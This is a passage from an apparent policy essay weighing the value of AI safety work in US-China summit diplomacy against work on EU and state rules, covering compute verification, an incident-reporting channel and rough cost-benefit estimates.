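A slowdown that includes China needs verification, because each government would fear that the other was still secretly training more powerful models. One way to check is to monitor the large computing clusters that such training needs, since they are harder to hide than software. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN panel's report puts about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and about 15% in China. An agreement between the two countries would therefore cover roughly 90% of that computing power.

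The figure leaves out smaller clusters, and a developer might learn to train a dangerous model on less hardware. But it shows why 87 signatures in New Delhi matter so little for this goal. Contributors who left the summits gave up access to dozens of governments with almost no frontier computing, which is much less than others gave up by abandoning work on relations between Washington and Beijing.

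Computing power is also in dispute between the United States and China. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese officials might suspect that inspectors sent to verify a slowdown were also looking for smuggled chips. Specialists could design checks that reveal little beyond how much training is taking place, but they would have to do this slow technical work before leaders ask for it.

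California's legislature or Congress could require American developers to slow down without a treaty. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI now say they favour a slowdown, and contributors who know those legislatures are better placed than diplomats to press for one.

### What it cost to leave

The events of the autumn support much of the case for leaving summit work. The New Delhi summit produced nothing on severe risks, so a contributor who skipped it lost very little. The attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from company leaders did more to bring the subject back into discussion than any campaign for a better declaration. A Treasury Secretary pursued the incident channel through trade talks. It is hard to find a point in these accounts where another summit specialist would have changed the outcome.

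EU and state rules also gave negotiators something to build on. Von der Leyen and Costa both credited the AI Act for Europe's influence, though they have reason to praise their own law. Triolo's requirements are better evidence, because he has no law to defend and puts mandatory domestic incident reporting first. The EU and California have started to introduce this reporting, but Congress has not. The US side of the channel may therefore depend on state rules that do not yet cover most losses of control, or on what companies choose to tell the federal government.

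The strongest argument against leaving the international talks concerns the technical details. Nearly two months after the September agreement, the governments had not announced a threshold for alerts, a list of staff or a procedure for responding. A small team of specialists who knew how agents fail and had some contacts in both capitals could have drafted all three in 2025 without an official mandate. Anyone who started after 25 September had less than eight weeks before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

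But the missing details are only weak evidence that officials had no drafts to work from. Officials may have had good proposals but disagreed about them, or agreed on procedures and kept them confidential. Some contributors had also stayed in diplomacy, including the Future of Life Institute's former summit lead and some of Longview's grantees. Only the negotiators could say whether they used any of these people's work, or looked for such work and found none.

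The earlier invented example helps show how large the loss could have been. In it, one prepared person was worth about 0.11 in a year when governments suddenly wanted a strong agreement. In 2026, governments wanted something much more modest. If a working incident channel reduced risk by a fifth as much as a regional law, instead of five times as much, and all else stayed the same, one prepared person would be worth 0.0045. That is ten times the figure for ordinary summit diplomacy, but below the original 0.007 for work on EU rules.

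If one outsider could raise the chance of agreement by only 1 percentage point instead of 5, because Trump and Xi decide such matters themselves, the value would fall to 0.0009. Even if an opening as small as the one in 2026 came every year, it would not justify moving people from Brussels. The case for keeping a diplomatic team still depends on the chance of a larger opening, perhaps after an accident that changes Trump's mind or under his successor.

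Funders in 2025 also rarely had to choose between Brussels and this sort of team, because the two jobs need different people. Somebody who understands Chinese AI policy and has contacts in Beijing would have added little to the drafting of the Code. Funders could have paid a few such people without weakening the work on regional law, and they still can. The incident channel still needs a threshold, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
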